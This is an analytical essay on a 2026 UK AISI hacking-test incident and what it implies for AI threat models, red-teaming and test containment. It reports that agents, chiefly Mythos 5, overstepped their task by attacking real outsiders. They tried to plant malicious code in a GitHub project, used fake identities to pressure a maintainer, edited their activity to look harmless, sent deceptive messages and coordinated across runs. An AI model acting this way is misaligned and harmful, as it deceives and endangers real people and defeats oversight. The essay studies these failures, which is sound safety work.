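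On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Within an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They later found that agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one run.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to real people. One agent left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used.

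The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute thinks it did these things to complete its task, which was difficult. In some runs the task looked impossible because a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the agent behaved this way in some other runs even though it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told it not to use the internet against real people either, because with earlier models it hadn't been clear that such an instruction was necessary.

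The faulty prompts also show a limit in Anthropic's check of its training tasks. As thezvi points out, the check considers what a model would learn by doing each task as intended. A task that is missing a piece or is too hard to do properly could teach a model to look for workarounds, even if the task had nothing to do with power.

Outside experts disagreed about how far the testers were to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished the year's incidents by cause. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and the institute had connected its test on purpose. All of them lacked monitoring, and he said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI-testing organisation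 Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was most surprised that the agents had unrestricted internet access.

### Did it think the people were real?

Mythos 5 was in a test and had reason to expect a simulated network, so it may have believed that the maintainer was simulated too. If so, its conduct would look more like an honest mistake, a category that Anthropic leaves out of its threat model.

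To find out, researchers at the institute re-ran the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often did reason that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

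UK AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed nobody was real, this information should have prevented at least some of the attacks. But the replays were themselves simulations, so a sufficiently suspicious model could have correctly disbelieved the researchers.

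Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because testers use simulations to avoid hurting people, so the excuse would otherwise apply to almost any bad result. The researchers also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since someone reading only the model's reasoning might conclude that no real person was involved.

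Anthropic became more critical of its own model. Its first statement, which appears in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), emphasised the need to discuss how to test AI agents safely. It published a fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the institute's October account. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic was calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

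The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer Claude models attacked less. But they disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at noticing tests. The institute found that they did say more often that they were being tested. If that awareness explains the lower rate of attacks, the rate is weak evidence of how the models would behave outside tests.

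### Was this on the list?

None of Anthropic's pathways describes what Mythos 5 did. The closest is hiding weaknesses in code, but that pathway concerns code that would help a later misaligned model, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to solve a puzzle. The two pathways outside the company don't fit either, because they involve other AI developers and governments, and the maintainer worked on an open-source project.

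Anthropic can fairly reply that it left such conduct out because it isn't severe enough, since one malicious change to one project wouldn't raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half. If so, the incident shows that the list's purpose was narrow, not that the list failed at it. thezvi found it odd that the company still left cyber risks out of its main threat models in August, although he understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. The institute's incident also doesn't show how much harm the same conduct could do if the software were more widely used and the maintainer less careful.

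The first pillar came closer than the list to predicting the incident. In April Anthropic had reported that its models would sometimes do things they shouldn't to complete a hard task. Someone who started from that tendency, and asked what it might lead to with an internet connection and an impossible assignment, could have thought of a model deceiving a stranger. Most of the list's routes, by contrast, make sense for a model that wants to weaken safety research or help its successors, and Mythos 5 didn't need any such ambition.

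We can learn much less from the incident about the second pillar, since the test took place outside Anthropic and without its internal safeguards. But it does raise a doubt about one piece of supporting evidence. Anthropic's alignment assessment in April included a section on the model's "limited opportunity for collusion". Three months later, agents in separate runs were helping each other through a public website. The institute had given them internet access but no other way to communicate.

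As with the September 2001 attacks, the moves were surprising but relied on familiar means. The institute knew that Mythos 5 could hack, and was measuring how well.

### What AI red teams look for

Red teams can ask an AI system to attack something and see whether it's able to, which bears mainly on the success pillar. They can also give it an ordinary task and see whether it attacks something unprompted, which bears on the attempt pillar. The July test was of the first kind, but its most important result bears on the attempt pillar.

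The institute has also tested directly for one of Anthropic's listed pathways. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues set four leading models to work as coding assistants inside an AI lab, looked for sabotage of safety research, and found no confirmed case. It was a test with another purpose that found conduct missing from the list. As the Millennium Challenge exercise showed, a red team's failure to find an attack is little evidence about attacks it never looked for.

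Since July, the institute has started testing for this conduct. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack outsiders when told only to complete a hacking challenge. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. This time other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real person could be affected.

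That makes the test safer but less realistic. The July agents interacted with a real website and real people, which made their behaviour strong evidence but also put strangers at risk. In a full simulation, a model is more likely to notice that something is artificial. This matters less when the model attacks anyway, as GPT-6 Astra did, than when it behaves well.

Testers also need enough runs to catch rare conduct. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are uncertain because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent. Conduct this frequent is easy to find if somebody looks, but rarer conduct is easy to miss. If a model did something once in a thousand runs, 43 independent runs would miss it about 96 per cent of the time, and testers would need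 roughly 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A company that ran the model a million times could expect about a thousand cases.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and changes to test design. In its August report, the institute wrote that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This amounts to making the second pillar strong enough to work if the first fails, which doesn't require a list of what the model might try.

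By the time its models reach the automated-research threshold, Anthropic aims to have a red team that is better at finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's restrictions) than all the outsiders it pays through its bug-bounty programmes combined. In thezvi's view, the company was not close in August to meeting all its goals for that threshold.

The goal lets Anthropic measure its team against real people who are trying hard, without having to predict how a future attacker will think. But Anthropic sets the outsiders' pay and access, so it could meet the goal by running a worse bounty programme.

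The overlap between the flaws that the red team and the outsiders find would tell us more about how many remain than whether the red team finds more. Suppose the red team finds 40 flaws and the outsiders find 30, of which 20 are the same. The red team has found two-thirds of the outsiders' flaws. If it has also found two-thirds of all flaws, there are about 60 in total, and since the two groups have found 50 between them, about ten are still unknown. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which is likely when they learn from the same published tricks.

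Both groups are also looking for ways people could misuse a model. A red team could fully meet Anthropic's goal and still have no reason to test what a model does when it has a hard puzzle and open internet access, and nobody has asked it to hurt anyone.
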